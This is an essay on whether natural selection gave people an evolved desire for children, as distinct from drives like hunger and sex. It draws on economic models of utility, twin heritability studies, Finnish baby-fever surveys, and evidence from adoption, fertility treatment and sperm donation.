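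The father's cortex has plenty to predict. His daughter's crying makes him tense and he relaxes when she stops, so he can learn to prevent whatever makes her cry. For the childless woman, the closest parallel to hunger would be an unpleasant bodily state that lasted until she had a child. Genes could perhaps produce a longing that eased whenever she held an infant. That would be a drive, and her sister's baby would ease it too, since her body can't detect whose infant it is. For only her own child to satisfy the longing, it would have to depend on something like the hormones of pregnancy and birth. She could then learn from other mothers that giving birth brings relief, and plan to have a child for that reason. But her goal would be relief, and she would have no reason to refuse a pill that brought it just as well.

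### The heritability of values

In *The heritability of human values*, Miller raises a different objection to Turner's inaccessibility argument, which he regards as a failure of imagination. He says that genes never need to find anything in an adult brain. Genetic variants produce slightly different brains, and the variants that lead to more successful behaviour spread. Nobody could write down in advance how genes build a spine or a heart either, but selection produced both.

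Miller's main evidence is that values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing how alike identical twins are with how alike fraternal twins are. Miller cites a 2015 review of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49. Other studies find that political and religious values are moderately heritable. The heritability of some traits also rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller thinks this is hard to explain if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth.

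Pope replied that he had never denied the influence of genes, and he roughly guessed that they explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. His and Turner's argument is about how genes exert that influence. Byrnes finds it unsurprising that genetic influence rises with age, because people with different innate rewards take years to seek out the friends, books and ways of life that suit them.

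Heritability can't show that genes attach value to a particular concept. Voting behaviour is heritable, but no gene can have evolved to make people value ballot papers. Genes that affect how anxious or sociable someone is could influence how they vote. A trait can also depend heavily on genes and have a heritability near zero. Genes give nearly everyone two eyes at birth, and most people who have only one lost the other through injury or disease. If selection had given everybody an equally strong desire for children, we couldn't detect it from differences in how many children people wanted.

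A genetic difference that changed people's attitude to one abstract thing, and nothing else about their behaviour, would be more informative. One of Turner's commenters suggested looking for such a difference in attitudes to power. For reproduction, the equivalent would be a variant that made people want children without changing their interest in sex, their response to babies or their general sociability. Finding one would be strong evidence that genes can influence the desire for children separately from those other traits, however indirect the mechanism.

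Miller also counts the backward-facing eyes of jumping spiders, which detect predators behind them, as a way of encoding a fear of death. The eyes do help the spider avoid death, but it only needs to respond to movement behind it, just as the reed warbler only needs to respond to open mouths and begging calls. Turner accepts that selection has made people afraid in situations where death is likely, but he doubts that any innate circuit responds to the thought of death itself.

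Miller is right, however, that selection doesn't need such a circuit. Suppose women differ genetically in how much they enjoy being with babies, and those who enjoy it more are more likely to want a baby and to have one. The variants behind this enjoyment would spread, and the wish for a baby would become more common and stronger, even though no gene specified where in the brain the concept of a baby forms. If variants arose that made women keener to have their own baby than to help with a sister's, selection could favour those too.

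The inaccessibility argument is therefore stronger as a claim that genes can't precisely control which learned concepts people value than as a claim that genes can't influence this at all. Genes can make it likely that people will come to value having children, but they probably have to do so through sights, sounds, bodily feelings and other people's approval. A desire that develops this way will vary with experience. A woman who grew up without younger children around might never acquire it, and a man who did might be just as happy with an adopted son.

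## When selection would favour the abstract goal over many drives

Suppose people had a concept of descendants and genes could lead them to want descendants. Selection would still have favoured this desire only if the people who had it left more descendants than the people who didn't. Somebody who is trying to have descendants won't necessarily end up with more of them than somebody who only wants food and sex. It depends on how well people can work out what leads to descendants, and on whether the desire replaces their drives or is added to them.

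### A planner with one goal

In the essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky imagines creatures that care only about inclusive fitness. They eat because they have concluded that they need food to reproduce, and they would give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful. They have no interest in sex with contraception. After menopause, females look after their grandchildren until they are so ill that they use more resources than they contribute, and then kill themselves.

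Yudkowsky thinks that, in principle, knowledge could replace every drive in a creature that wants to reproduce. People sometimes object that a creature without hunger would starve, but he answers that if it knows this and wants to reproduce, it has a reason to eat. He makes the same argument about curiosity. People often learn useful things by exploring for no particular reason, and a planner that knew this would explore too.

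Yudkowsky's explanation of why no such planner exists is historical. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before they could reason about distant consequences. An animal can't foresee that sugar eaten in autumn will become fat that keeps it alive until it mates in spring, but if apples taste good, it only has to work out how to get more apples. When human ancestors became able to plan ahead, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding, which required a fairly small change to their brains. Converting their drives into explicit knowledge that served one goal would have required rebuilding the whole system. Selection can't do that in one step, because it works through small changes, and a change that does serious harm disappears before later changes can make it useful. He thinks that another billion years of selection might produce the planner.

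This explains well why people still have drives, but not why selection could not have added a desire for descendants, since adding one more desire doesn't require rebuilding anything. The essay also says little about how the planner would get its knowledge, and economists have found good reasons to think this would be very difficult.

### What one life can teach

Economists describe what somebody wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The person chooses the action with the highest expected number. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, asked which utility function selection would favour in individuals who face unfamiliar choices. He modelled these choices as a two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers that pay out at unknown rates. The levers could represent two places to look for food.

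In the model, the payouts are amounts of food, and how fast an individual produces offspring depends on how much it eats. Robson showed that an individual with many chances to choose can do as well as possible by following a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities. It has to value each amount of food by the number of offspring it can be expected to produce. He also showed that any rule that does equally well, whatever the payout rates, must in effect value food this way.

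An individual could instead ignore the food and count the offspring it has after using each lever. Robson, in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), replies that it would have too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate this with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual that tries each option once, adopts whichever produced more and tosses a coin if they tie will adopt the worse option a third of the time. An individual born preferring A never makes this mistake.

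Most habits have much smaller effects. Imagine that the number of surviving children people have follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. This is the distribution that results when events occur independently at a constant average rate, and its variance equals its mean. Now imagine that eating a certain root raises the mean by 1%, to 2.02. If someone compares n people who eat the root with n who don't, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about:

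√(2/n + 2/n) = 2/√n

The sample size n has to be 40,000 for the difference of 0.02 to be twice the standard error. Nobody in a prehistoric band could have known that many people, let alone kept track of what they ate and how many of their children survived.

Selection can still respond to an effect of this size, even if nobody notices that the root does any good. Suppose a gene variant makes people like the root, and each copy of it leaves 1% more copies in the next generation than other variants do. In a large population, the variant would go from 1% of all copies of the gene to 99% in about 920 generations, or 23,000 years at 25 years per generation.

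Larger effects are easier to notice. If a habit raised the average number of surviving children from 2 to 3, about 20 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference, so a village might well discover it. People can also learn from their elders, although traditions preserve useless customs as well as useful ones. A planner could therefore discover that a berry is poisonous, but it would miss many smaller effects of diet or choice of partner. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* points out that the full results of a choice also arrive too late to guide the person making it.

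Robson compares utility to the way the chess computer Deep Blue evaluated positions. Deep Blue could search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scored each position based on the remaining pieces and their placement. Unlike Symons's imaginary program with only the rule "win", it could distinguish a good position from a bad one long before the end of the game. Hunger and fear could similarly guide an animal well before it has any grandchildren.

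Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson gives no evidence that human ancestors faced anything like a repeated choice between two gambles. This is a fair criticism of the claim that selection produced exactly the utility function in Robson's model. It is weaker against the point about small samples, which applies to anyone who tries to learn from their own offspring, whatever choices they face.

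### When it pays to value food for itself

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, worked out when selection would favour valuing only the final outcome. In their model, a person can eat some food or leave it. His chance of success, which could mean living long enough to reproduce, is p if he eats and q if he doesn't. He has to estimate both. He values success at 1 and the act of eating at y, so he eats when:

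y + δ > 0

Here δ is his estimate of p minus his estimate of q. If y is zero, he cares only about success and eats only as a means to it. The true difference, p − q, is Δ. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of y satisfies:

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

Whenever the person is exactly undecided, eating and not eating should on average be equally good for his chance of success. So y should be zero only if two options that look equally good to him really are equally good on average. Someone who understands the world perfectly meets this condition. For him, a desire to have as many descendants as possible works better than any set of desires that also includes food and sex, because a liking for food would only lead him to eat when he shouldn't.

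People with less perfect knowledge usually don't meet the condition. In one of the paper's examples, the person knows p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. q is always one-third, but his impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. If he values only success, he eats whenever p is higher than this impression. When the two are equal, p is one-half on average, so eating would raise his chance of success by one-sixth, which means he turns down food too often. A liking for food, y, partly makes up for his ignorance. The best value of y is one-third, which raises his overall chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. If he knew q, he could reach 55.6% by valuing success alone.

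The best strength for a desire depends on the mistakes it corrects, which may have little to do with how important its object is. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people don't need to value courtship for itself if they like sex and know what leads to it. By contrast, people can't go without blinking for more than a few seconds, however much they want to. They are unlikely to have reliable information that not blinking would be a good idea, so leaving the decision to their judgement has little advantage.

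Selection might instead have given people the better knowledge that Yudkowsky's planner would need. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is much harder than adjusting what people like. If eating carrots helps people, and some like them slightly more than others do, that liking can spread, however complicated the reason carrots help. Selection would have to find the right wiring among vastly more possibilities to build in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on health, and the planner would need thousands of such facts.

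Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary paper, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that people misjudge the evidence. In their model, a person reasons perfectly about what she observes but lacks information that has shaped her genes over many generations. If she had both kinds of information, it would be best for her to value offspring alone. Since she doesn't, the best utility function can take this form:

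U = F + α(x, s)

F is her quality-adjusted number of offspring, x is her action, and s is the inherited information. The second term makes some actions attractive in themselves.

She might, for example, be deciding how much fat to eat. Her own observations suggest 10 units a day, while the information she inherited from her ancestors' experience suggests 20 and is three times as reliable. The best choice is a weighted average, 17.5 units. She will choose it if she wants offspring and also has a dislike, of the right strength, for eating more or less than 20 units. This dislike should get weaker as her own information becomes more reliable. She should want only offspring if her own information were perfect, and care only about eating 20 units if the inherited information were perfect.

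The same reasoning may explain why someone hiking across Baffin Island worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although Rayo and Robson say that the rivers are more dangerous overall. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a bear, so a strong innate fear of bears does little harm. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and have to judge the current for themselves.

These two papers explain why people want things besides offspring, but not why anyone would lack a desire for offspring. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a person who placed no value on reproductive success would do worse, because he would ignore everything he knew about how to achieve it. In Rayo and Robson's, the desire for offspring disappears only in the extreme case where a person's own information is worthless by comparison.

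However, in both models the individual has beliefs about reproductive success from the start. A reed warbler with no concept of offspring can't have such beliefs, so valuing offspring wouldn't help it. Rayo and Robson also note that their formula isn't the only one that leads to the best choices. Since the number of offspring depends on a person's actions and circumstances, a utility function that refers only to these could produce the same behaviour. A mother who wants her children to be warm, fed and safe may therefore do everything a mother who wants descendants would do.

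The economists Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool that motivates people by ranking their possible actions. They find that evolution favours happiness that depends on how well someone is doing against a benchmark, which changes with experience and with what their peers achieve. Happiness therefore keeps returning to its long-term average. If this applies to children, a third child might delight a couple for a year or two and then seem normal, while a father of four might feel unsuccessful among neighbours with seven. So even if parents are no happier than other people in the long run, selection could still have given them a strong desire for children.

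### The argument from grandchildren

*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used*, a LessWrong post about training AI systems, argues, as Pope does, that people did not evolve to value inclusive fitness because their ancestors lacked the concept. A commenter replied that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with other people's, and that this number is a very good proxy for inclusive fitness. If the missing concept had been the main obstacle, the commenter argued, people would have evolved to plan directly for having many grandchildren.

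The commenter's evidence that they didn't is introspective. Imagining a couple of grandchildren feels slightly nicer than imagining none, but imagining a hundred feels worse, partly because of the loss of calm and comfort. A wish to read books influences the commenter's daily behaviour far more than any thought of children or grandchildren.

One person's introspection is weak evidence about people in general, and the hundred grandchildren are a particularly poor test. In a population of constant size, a couple has on average two children who survive to have children of their own, and so about four such grandchildren. Hardly anyone's ancestors had to choose between four grandchildren and a hundred, so selection had little chance to shape how people feel about the larger number. The difference in feeling between having none and having two is more relevant, and the commenter's goes in the direction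 selection would favour.

Still, the commenter is clearly right that most people don't organise their lives around having as many grandchildren as possible, even though nearly everyone understands what a grandchild is. Understanding a concept is therefore not enough to make it someone's main goal. The argument leaves open whether people have a weaker desire for grandchildren. It is also less convincing for other animals. The commenter suggests that many of them could count their grandchildren, but an animal that can tell three from four still needs to know which of the young around it are its offspring's offspring.

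The commenter also claims that a person who cared only about the number of their grandchildren would have higher fitness than one with ordinary motives, especially today but probably in ancestral conditions too. The economic models give reason to doubt this about the past. Such a person would have had no hunger, fear or love to make up for what they didn't know. People born unable to feel pain illustrate the danger. As adults they know injuries are harmful and want to avoid them, but they still tend to burn themselves and damage their joints without noticing.

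### Four possible obstacles

If the concept was available, something else must have kept grandchildren from becoming people's main goal. The commenter suggests four possibilities: the effort thinking takes, limited foresight, evolution's dependence on existing mechanisms, and genes' indirect influence on goals.

Reasoning from an abstract goal takes time and effort, which is a good reason to leave quick decisions, such as whether to jump back from a snake, to drives. This matters much less for choosing a husband or wife, which a family may discuss for months. It would also take a lot of thought to work out that good friendships within the tribe lead to more grandchildren, and someone who simply likes having friends can skip this reasoning. But someone who aimed at reproductive success wouldn't have to repeat it every day, just as people who work for money rarely stop to consider why they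 need it.

Poor foresight is a more serious problem, because a bad plan can be worse than no plan. Suppose that overruling a drive adds 0.02 grandchildren on average when the plan is right and subtracts 0.05 when it is wrong. Selection then favours planning only if the plan is right more than five times out of seven, even if thinking takes no time or energy. Most animals probably can't predict effects on something as remote as grandchildren that reliably. People can plan decades ahead, and some of the relevant facts are easy to see, such as that children die if the family runs out of food in winter.

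A desire for grandchildren gives an advantage only when it changes what people do, and love and sexual desire often lead to the same choices. Parents who love their children, for example, will store food for the winter whether or not they want grandchildren. Even a simpler desire to have children would usually be enough, since people with more children tend to have more grandchildren. Wanting children and wanting grandchildren lead to different choices when, for instance, a farmer has enough land for two sons to marry on but not for six. So the lack of a strong desire for grandchildren is weak evidence about whether selection has made people want children.

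The third obstacle is essentially Yudkowsky's point about drives. It explains well why a desire for grandchildren didn't replace hunger. A person who lost her hunger before she knew enough to manage without it would probably have eaten too little. Once a desire for grandchildren had appeared alongside hunger, losing hunger would have brought little advantage. But existing drives don't prevent a new desire from becoming one motive among many, and they might even help. Parents who already valued their children's happiness would have a reason to want grandchildren too if their children longed for babies.

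A desire for grandchildren is probably harder for genes to produce than a desire for children. A woman can learn to love a grandchild once she holds it, just as she learned to love her own baby, but by then she has usually finished having children. To affect how many children she has, the desire would have to influence her at twenty, when she has no experience of being a grandmother and no bodily signal that could teach her to want grandchildren.

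### Four conditions for selection to act

The writer of the original post first replied that a count of grandchildren is still only a proxy for inclusive fitness, and that evolution has probably given people some desire for surviving grandchildren. The commenter answered with the introspective evidence and the four obstacles. In a second reply, the writer listed what selection needs before it can strengthen a goal:

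1. People sometimes want the thing and use that desire in making plans.
2. They carry out those plans.
3. The plans work, so the people who make them don't, for example, die from overthinking.
4. Genetic differences can make people more or less likely to do all this.

Inclusive fitness fails the first condition, because nobody could plan for it without having the concept. The writer suggests that a desire for grandchildren may have met the first condition but failed the second or third. The writer admits that this account fits the evidence but may not explain it better than other theories do.

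The four conditions are correct, but they are largely the ordinary requirements of natural selection applied to a goal. Any trait has to occur, improve reproduction and be heritable before selection can spread it. Listing the conditions doesn't show which one failed, and if people do have some desire for grandchildren, perhaps none failed. A desire could meet all four and still be weak because it made little difference to how many descendants people left.

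The size of the advantage also determines how fast a desire can spread. A variant that strengthened the desire and gained a 0.1% advantage per generation would take about 9,200 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population's gene copies. Even if people were thinking about their descendants 100,000 years ago, there have been only 4,000 generations since. With a 1% advantage, 920 generations would be enough, but if the concept is only 2,500 years old, a variant that started at 1% would still be below 3%. Selection could have strengthened the desire sooner by acting on many variants that were already common.

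Nobody has measured how large the advantage was. For most of human history, it was probably smaller than it would be today, because people who wanted sex usually had children whether or not they planned to. A desire for children would have mattered most in the decisions that sexual desire left open, such as whether to marry, end a pregnancy or keep a newborn in a bad year.

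## Whether people have an evolved desire for children

Many people want children years before they have any, and some go to great trouble and expense to have them. This desire is the closest known case of an abstract goal connected with reproduction, because the child they want doesn't exist yet. Researchers disagree about where the desire comes from. It could be a by-product of sexual desire and the urge to look after infants, something people learn from their culture, or an adaptation in its own right.

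### By-product, culture or adaptation

The Conversation's *Maternal instinct and biology* argues that people didn't need an evolved desire for children, because sexual desire was enough to make them reproduce until contraception became available. Any inherited indifference to sex died out because the people who had it did not reproduce. Once a baby arrives, the hormone oxytocin triggers the flow of milk and strengthens the mother's bond with her child. Virgin mice can learn to respond to pups' distress calls after oxytocin injections. In 1989, the Darwinian anthropologist Paul Turke similarly thought that people have no strong innate wish to conceive, apart from their wish for sex, but that once their children are born, raising them well is one of their strongest conscious goals.

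These mechanisms don't explain why anyone would want a child in advance. In *The Limits to Low Fertility*, Foster (2000) suggested that selection gave people a disposition to nurture, and that people, unlike other animals, can notice this disposition and turn it into a conscious wish for a child. She argued that the need to nurture, together with social pressure, would lead most women to want at least one child, so fertility in industrialised countries had probably already fallen about as far as it could. Childlessness in Finland has risen steeply since then. This is stronger evidence against her forecast than against her explanation of the desire for children, because people who want a child may not find a partner or may wait too long.

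On the cultural account, people want children because their parents, friends and religion have taught them that adults have families. The best evidence for this is that the number of children people want changes much faster than genes can. In a study of Finns born between 1970 and 1994, the later-born groups gave a lower ideal number of children for themselves (Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, 2023). Such figures show that culture affects how many children people want, but the desire for children could still be innate, just as hunger is innate even though what people eat changes from decade to decade.

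On the adaptation account, selection favoured the desire itself because people who felt it had more surviving children, or had them at better times. Pregnancy is physically demanding and dangerous for women, so a desire that became stronger when a woman had a reliable partner, enough food and relatives to help could have been very useful. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* proposes 15 kinds of outcome that people evolved to pursue, and lists copulation and surviving offspring separately. This list is a theoretical proposal and doesn't show that people have a separate motive for each outcome.

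In *Reflections on Demographic, Evolutionary, and Genetic Approaches*, the demographer John Hobcraft points out that a disposition to have sex and a disposition to reproduce would both have led to regular conception in a traditional society. He saw that contraception makes it possible to compare these ideas, because people can now have sex without reproducing. If people have a direct disposition to reproduce, very low fertility should be harder to reach, because they would need stronger competing desires to overcome that disposition. Low fertility therefore fits the by-product account somewhat better. The evidence isn't decisive, because careers and housing costs can compete strongly with a desire for children, and one child may be enough to satisfy it.

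### Brase and Brase's studies of baby fever

Gary Brase, a psychologist at Kansas State University, and his wife Sandra Brase studied "baby fever", a visceral physical and emotional desire to have a baby. They became interested in it after their second child was born, when she noticed a change in how much she wanted more children. *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making* (Brase and Brase, 2012) reports a series of studies with 337 undergraduates and 853 people from the general population, whom they reached online.

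Participants rated how often they felt the desire for a baby on a scale. According to Kansas State University's *Ga ga for goo goo* (2011), the researchers also asked about other desires, such as those for sex, money and fame, to see where a baby ranked among them. Both sexes reported wanting a baby, but women wanted one more often than they wanted sex, while men wanted sex more often. The difference between the sexes in wanting a baby was distinct from any difference in their general desire for sex, and the results held in the more varied internet sample. Gary Brase told Live Science that women felt the desire for a baby less often as they got older and as they had children, whereas men tended to feel it more often with age.

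The researchers then asked people what made them want or not want a baby, and built a questionnaire from the answers. To analyse it they used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers tend to go together. They found three factors that predicted how much someone wanted a baby:

- Positive exposure, such as cuddling babies, looking after them, and looking at baby clothes and toys.
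- Negative exposure, such as crying, tantrums, nappies and spit-up.
- Trade-offs with education, career, money and social life.

The published questionnaire, Brase and Brase's *Attitude towards Babies Scale (ABS)*, has 24 statements, and a person's score on each factor is the average of their answers to that factor's statements. Separate scores are useful because a person can both like babies and be put off by them. Some participants scored high on both the positive and negative factors and felt very conflicted about having children.

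Gary Brase concluded that there was little support for either gender roles or misplaced nurturance as the main cause of baby fever. He and his wife favour the idea that it is an emotional signal that now could be a good time to have a child. Their results are good evidence that wanting a baby is distinct from sexual desire, but much weaker evidence against Foster's account, because cuddling and looking after babies are what would arouse a disposition to nurture.

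The trade-offs fit an emotion that evolved to time births, but they also fit a desire with any other origin. People who want a dog also consider the cost and who will look after it during holidays, and nobody concludes that selection designed their desire to respond to those concerns. The difference between men and women doesn't settle the matter either, because women might want babies more often because of their biology or because adults gave them dolls as children and talked to them about becoming mothers.

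### Longing for a child in Finland

A survey of 1,560 Finns included the question "Have you felt a strong wish to have your own child?", according to Econlib's (2010) summary of an article in the *Journal of Evolutionary Psychology*. Among people in their twenties, more than two-thirds of women had felt such a wish, compared with less than half of men. Among people in their thirties, 86% of women and 70% of men had. Women were more than three times as likely as men to say that they felt it often. Econlib notes that men and women in most countries want almost the same number of children, and infers that women want children more strongly without wanting more of them.

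*Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation* (Rotkirch, Väisänen and colleagues, 2011) examined the longing for a child in Finnish men. About a third of the men said they first felt it only when they were already trying to have a child, so it can't have been why they started trying. They may have started because their partner wanted a child, or because they had decided it was time. The paper suggests that the longing may help men keep trying and prepare for fatherhood. Men's longing was unrelated to their income or education, but it was related to whether they were married and how many relationships they had had. It led to a child less often than women's longing did.

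The survey organisation, the Finnish family federation Väestöliitto, still collects such data. Its *Family barometer questionnaire 2023* (2024) includes the question "Have you felt a strong desire to have a child ('baby fever')?", with the answers no, one to three times, and multiple times. Respondents who have felt it also report whether they had a child because of it and when they felt it, with options including adolescence, falling in love, the birth of a friend's child and a life crisis.

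Anna Rotkirch, who works at the federation, reports in *Think about it all the time* (2026) that most respondents who had felt the longing said it first came when they were trying for a pregnancy, in their youth, or in no particular situation. About one in seven first felt it when they fell in love or were in a steady relationship, and a similar share when a friend or relative had a child. Many couldn't name a particular trigger, which Rotkirch takes as a sign that hormones, personality and bodily cues are important. But people also can't say when they learned most of what they know about family life, so a wish absorbed gradually from their culture would produce the same answers.

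The share of Finns who had ever felt baby fever was much lower in 2023 than in 2007. Genes can't have changed much in 16 years, so circumstances must strongly influence whether people feel this desire, or at least whether they report it. This fits the cultural account well, but it is also compatible with an evolved desire that responds to cues, since people who rarely hold a baby or have no partner would feel it less.

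An account that can explain both a rise and a fall in longing for children is hard to test unless researchers specify the cues in advance. Rotkirch and her colleagues did this for the timing of births, using Finnish population registers for people born between 1960 and 1980. They predicted that people who stood to lose more income by becoming parents would have their first child later. They also predicted that people whose parents or siblings had died would have theirs earlier, because deaths in the family might signal a short life or leave fewer relatives able to help later. Both predictions were correct, and the two effects were independent. The result supports the idea that people respond to such cues, but it doesn't show that selection produced the response, since someone who has lost a parent may simply decide not to put off having children.

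### Pictures, videos and studies outside Europe

McAllister, Pepper and colleagues (2016) complain in *The evolved psychological mechanisms of fertility motivation* that much of the research on fertility only looks for correlations with ecological, social and economic factors. They recommend experiments, but note that the existing ones have weaknesses too, including that few involve people outside rich Western countries. Rotkirch describes a US experiment in which Nelson-Coffey and Cavanaugh showed young adults positive pictures of parents with their children. These participants then reported a stronger longing for a baby of their own than the control groups did, largely because the pictures made them feel empathy.

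Rotkirch also cites a Chinese study by Zhou and Zhao, which found that young childless people who watched more baby videos online had a stronger desire for children. People who already want a baby probably watch more of these videos, but some viewers said that seeing happy families had made them want children more.

These findings, like the Finns' reports about their friends' babies, are weak evidence against the idea that people only want to be near an infant. An afternoon with a friend's baby seems to start the longing in some people, whereas it should ease the longing if being near an infant were all they wanted. But the smell of bread can also make someone hungrier, so a short visit doesn't show what would satisfy the desire. A study that followed childless people living with a sister's baby for a year or two would be more informative.

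*Psychological fertility motivations and short-term fertility plans among partnered Chinese adults* distinguishes emotional fulfilment, traditional usefulness and responsibility to the family as motives for having children among married or cohabiting people aged 22 to 49. Only emotional fulfilment resembles baby fever. Someone might therefore want a child without ever having felt the longing that the Finnish and American studies measure, and surveys of baby fever would miss that desire.

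### Adoption, fertility treatment and donor conception

For most of history, sex, pregnancy, genetic parenthood and raising a child usually went together. Modern medicine and adoption let people have some of these without the others, so their choices are evidence of which ones they want.

Couples who go through fertility treatment can already have sex, and the infant they want is not yet there to care for. They put up with injections, expense and repeated disappointment because they expect to have a child as a result. This behavior is clearly goal-directed, since they try another way to reach the same outcome when the usual one fails, which was Dretske's early condition for representing something distant. Fertility treatment is also not very rare. Rotkirch reports that assisted reproduction contributes between 3% and almost 9% of total fertility, depending on the country and the method of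 calculation.

*Threat of biographical disruption*, a study of people who faced infertility after cancer, found that 73% of the women and 68% of the men who answered agreed that parenthood was a more important goal than a satisfying career. These figures probably overstate how much most people value parenthood, because someone who has lost the chance of a child, or fears losing it, may value it more, and people who don't mind infertility may be less likely to take part in such a study.

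Adoption separates bringing up a child from having a genetic one. Adoptive parents know that the child isn't genetically theirs, and most love it anyway. Someone who wanted only genetic offspring would have no reason to adopt unless it brought some other advantage, so many people must want a child to bring up. Many couples, though, adopt only after trying to conceive. They may prefer a genetic child, want to experience pregnancy, or want to avoid the years of waiting and official checks that adoption can involve. Adoption by a fertile couple is better evidence that genes don't matter to the parents.

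Donor conception separates these motives further. With a donor's egg and her partner's sperm, a woman can give birth to a child who is genetically his but not hers. With a donated embryo, the child is genetically related to neither of them. A couple who would rather use a donated embryo than adopt a newborn can't be choosing it to pass on their genes, and probably care about pregnancy and birth.

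A man who agrees to use donor sperm will spend years raising another man's genetic child. Unlike a reed warbler feeding a cuckoo, he knows the child isn't genetically his, so his choice shows that he wants to be a father even without a genetic child. He may still have preferred one, and he may have agreed mainly because his wife wanted to be pregnant.

Sperm donors can have genetic children without bringing them up. As Pope pointed out, this would suit a man who cared only about inclusive fitness, yet few men seek it out. Sperm banks reject most applicants, which can explain why there are few donors, but not why so few men apply. Suppose that a bank accepts one applicant in twenty and that each accepted donor fathers ten children. An application would then produce half a child on average in return for a few appointments, whereas bringing up one child takes about eighteen years.

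Some men have never thought of donating sperm, so we can't infer from their behaviour what they would choose. Others dislike the idea of having children they will never meet. Their reluctance is good evidence that they don't want genetic offspring as such, but it doesn't count against a desire for children they would know and bring up, which is still at the third level of abstraction.

Voluntary childlessness shows that some people lack even this desire, or have other desires that outweigh it. The Conversation cites a survey of more than 7,000 Australian women aged 22 to 27, in which nearly 10% didn't want children. In Finland, the share of people who preferred a life without children rose from about 5% at the start of the century to about 12% in the 2010s. But a desire doesn't have to be universal to have evolved. Some people have no interest in sex, and this doesn't show that sexual desire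 is purely cultural.

Childlessness by itself is even weaker evidence of what people want. Among childless Finns who said they intended to have a child within two years, fewer than half did.

### Soares and Tekofsky on maximising fitness

The AI researcher Nate Soares accepts that many people care a great deal about having children, but he denies that they are trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, because they regularly trade it against other things they value. He asks readers to imagine being offered a replacement for their enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery. The replacement would be better at everything the enjoyment evolved to do, such as leading them to settle in safe places with plenty of food. They would also be compensated exactly if losing the enjoyment made them less attractive to partners. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people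 to refuse.

In his second, harsher offer, the reader would die, and something made of the same atoms would take their place and spread their genes as effectively as possible. For a pure fitness maximiser, this would be close to the best possible offer.

Shoshannah Tekofsky replied in an essay that some people do optimise for inclusive fitness. They choose partners for their health and their qualities as parents, give up careers that would leave no room for a family, and consider their future children in every major decision. She also thought Soares's examples put people off because they involved brain surgery by strangers. She proposed a pill that would make healthy food taste delicious and unhealthy food horrible, and predicted most people would want it or one like it.

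A commenter said he would gladly take the pill, but to lose weight and live longer. Having more children hadn't occurred to him. His answer shows why the pill is a poor way to separate a desire for reproductive fitness from other desires, since good health helps with almost anything a person might want. Soares's offers are better tests because they make people choose between reproductive fitness and something else they value.

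Tekofsky also said that during her first pregnancy she began to feel part of an organism that stretched across generations, which seemed to her to point strongly towards fitness. A commenter answered that someone who had been maximising inclusive fitness all along would already have cared about her cousins in the same way, at one-eighth of the strength. A change during pregnancy looks much more like the beginning of a mother's attachment to her child.

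Tekofsky then withdrew her claim, though she left the essay online with an explanation. She said she had mixed a colloquial sense of "optimizer" with an inner sense of optimising, while Soares had meant the word strictly. She had already admitted in the essay that she would turn down his second offer.

She was right to withdraw the claim that some people are maximisers. Commenters pointed out that even the fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm on patients don't seem to have spent their wealth on surrogate mothers, which would have given them more children. But her examples of people who arrange their careers and marriages around future children are still good evidence that having children is an important goal for some people. Soares's thought experiments don't count against this, because a person can refuse to give up art to have extra descendants and still want two children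 very much.

### What people's own accounts leave open

The evidence therefore supports a desire at the third level of abstraction, having children of one's own, if that includes nongenetic children raised from birth. The evidence for a desire for genetic children is weaker, because many people seem content without them. Some people also care about a long line of descendants, the fourth level, but surveys of baby fever don't ask about grandchildren. Nobody in these studies behaves as though inclusive fitness were their goal.

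It is much harder to tell whether the desire evolved, and asking people doesn't help much. In the study of infertility after cancer, 61% of the women and 53% of the men agreed that they were "born to be a parent". *Role of HIV in the desire of procreation and motherhood* describes interviews with women in Spain who had trouble saying why they wanted children and spoke of "maternal instinct", liking children or destiny. These people are probably reporting their feelings accurately, but they can't observe where the feelings came from. Even a visceral reaction can be learned. For example, many Europeans feel sick at the thought of eating insects, which people elsewhere enjoy.

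People's reports of how others influence them are also unreliable. *Motives for desiring children among individuals of different sexual–romantic orientations* compares four groups, all of which rated social acceptance and identity as the least important of four sets of motives for or against having children. These ratings would count against the cultural account if they were accurate, but someone who grew up expecting to become a parent may experience that expectation as their own wish, and few people like to say that they want a baby to fit in.

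The by-product and adaptation accounts are especially hard to separate because both could be partly true. A wish for children may have begun, as Foster suggests, when people noticed how much they enjoyed caring for infants. If the wish then led some of them to keep a newborn in a bad year, selection could have strengthened it. A genetic variant or hormone that affected only the wish for a child would be evidence that the wish has its own mechanism.

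## How selection acts on that desire where contraception is common

Couples with reliable contraception usually have a child only if they decide to. So if one couple wants three children and another wants one, the first will probably have more, and any genes that contributed to their desire for more children will become more common.

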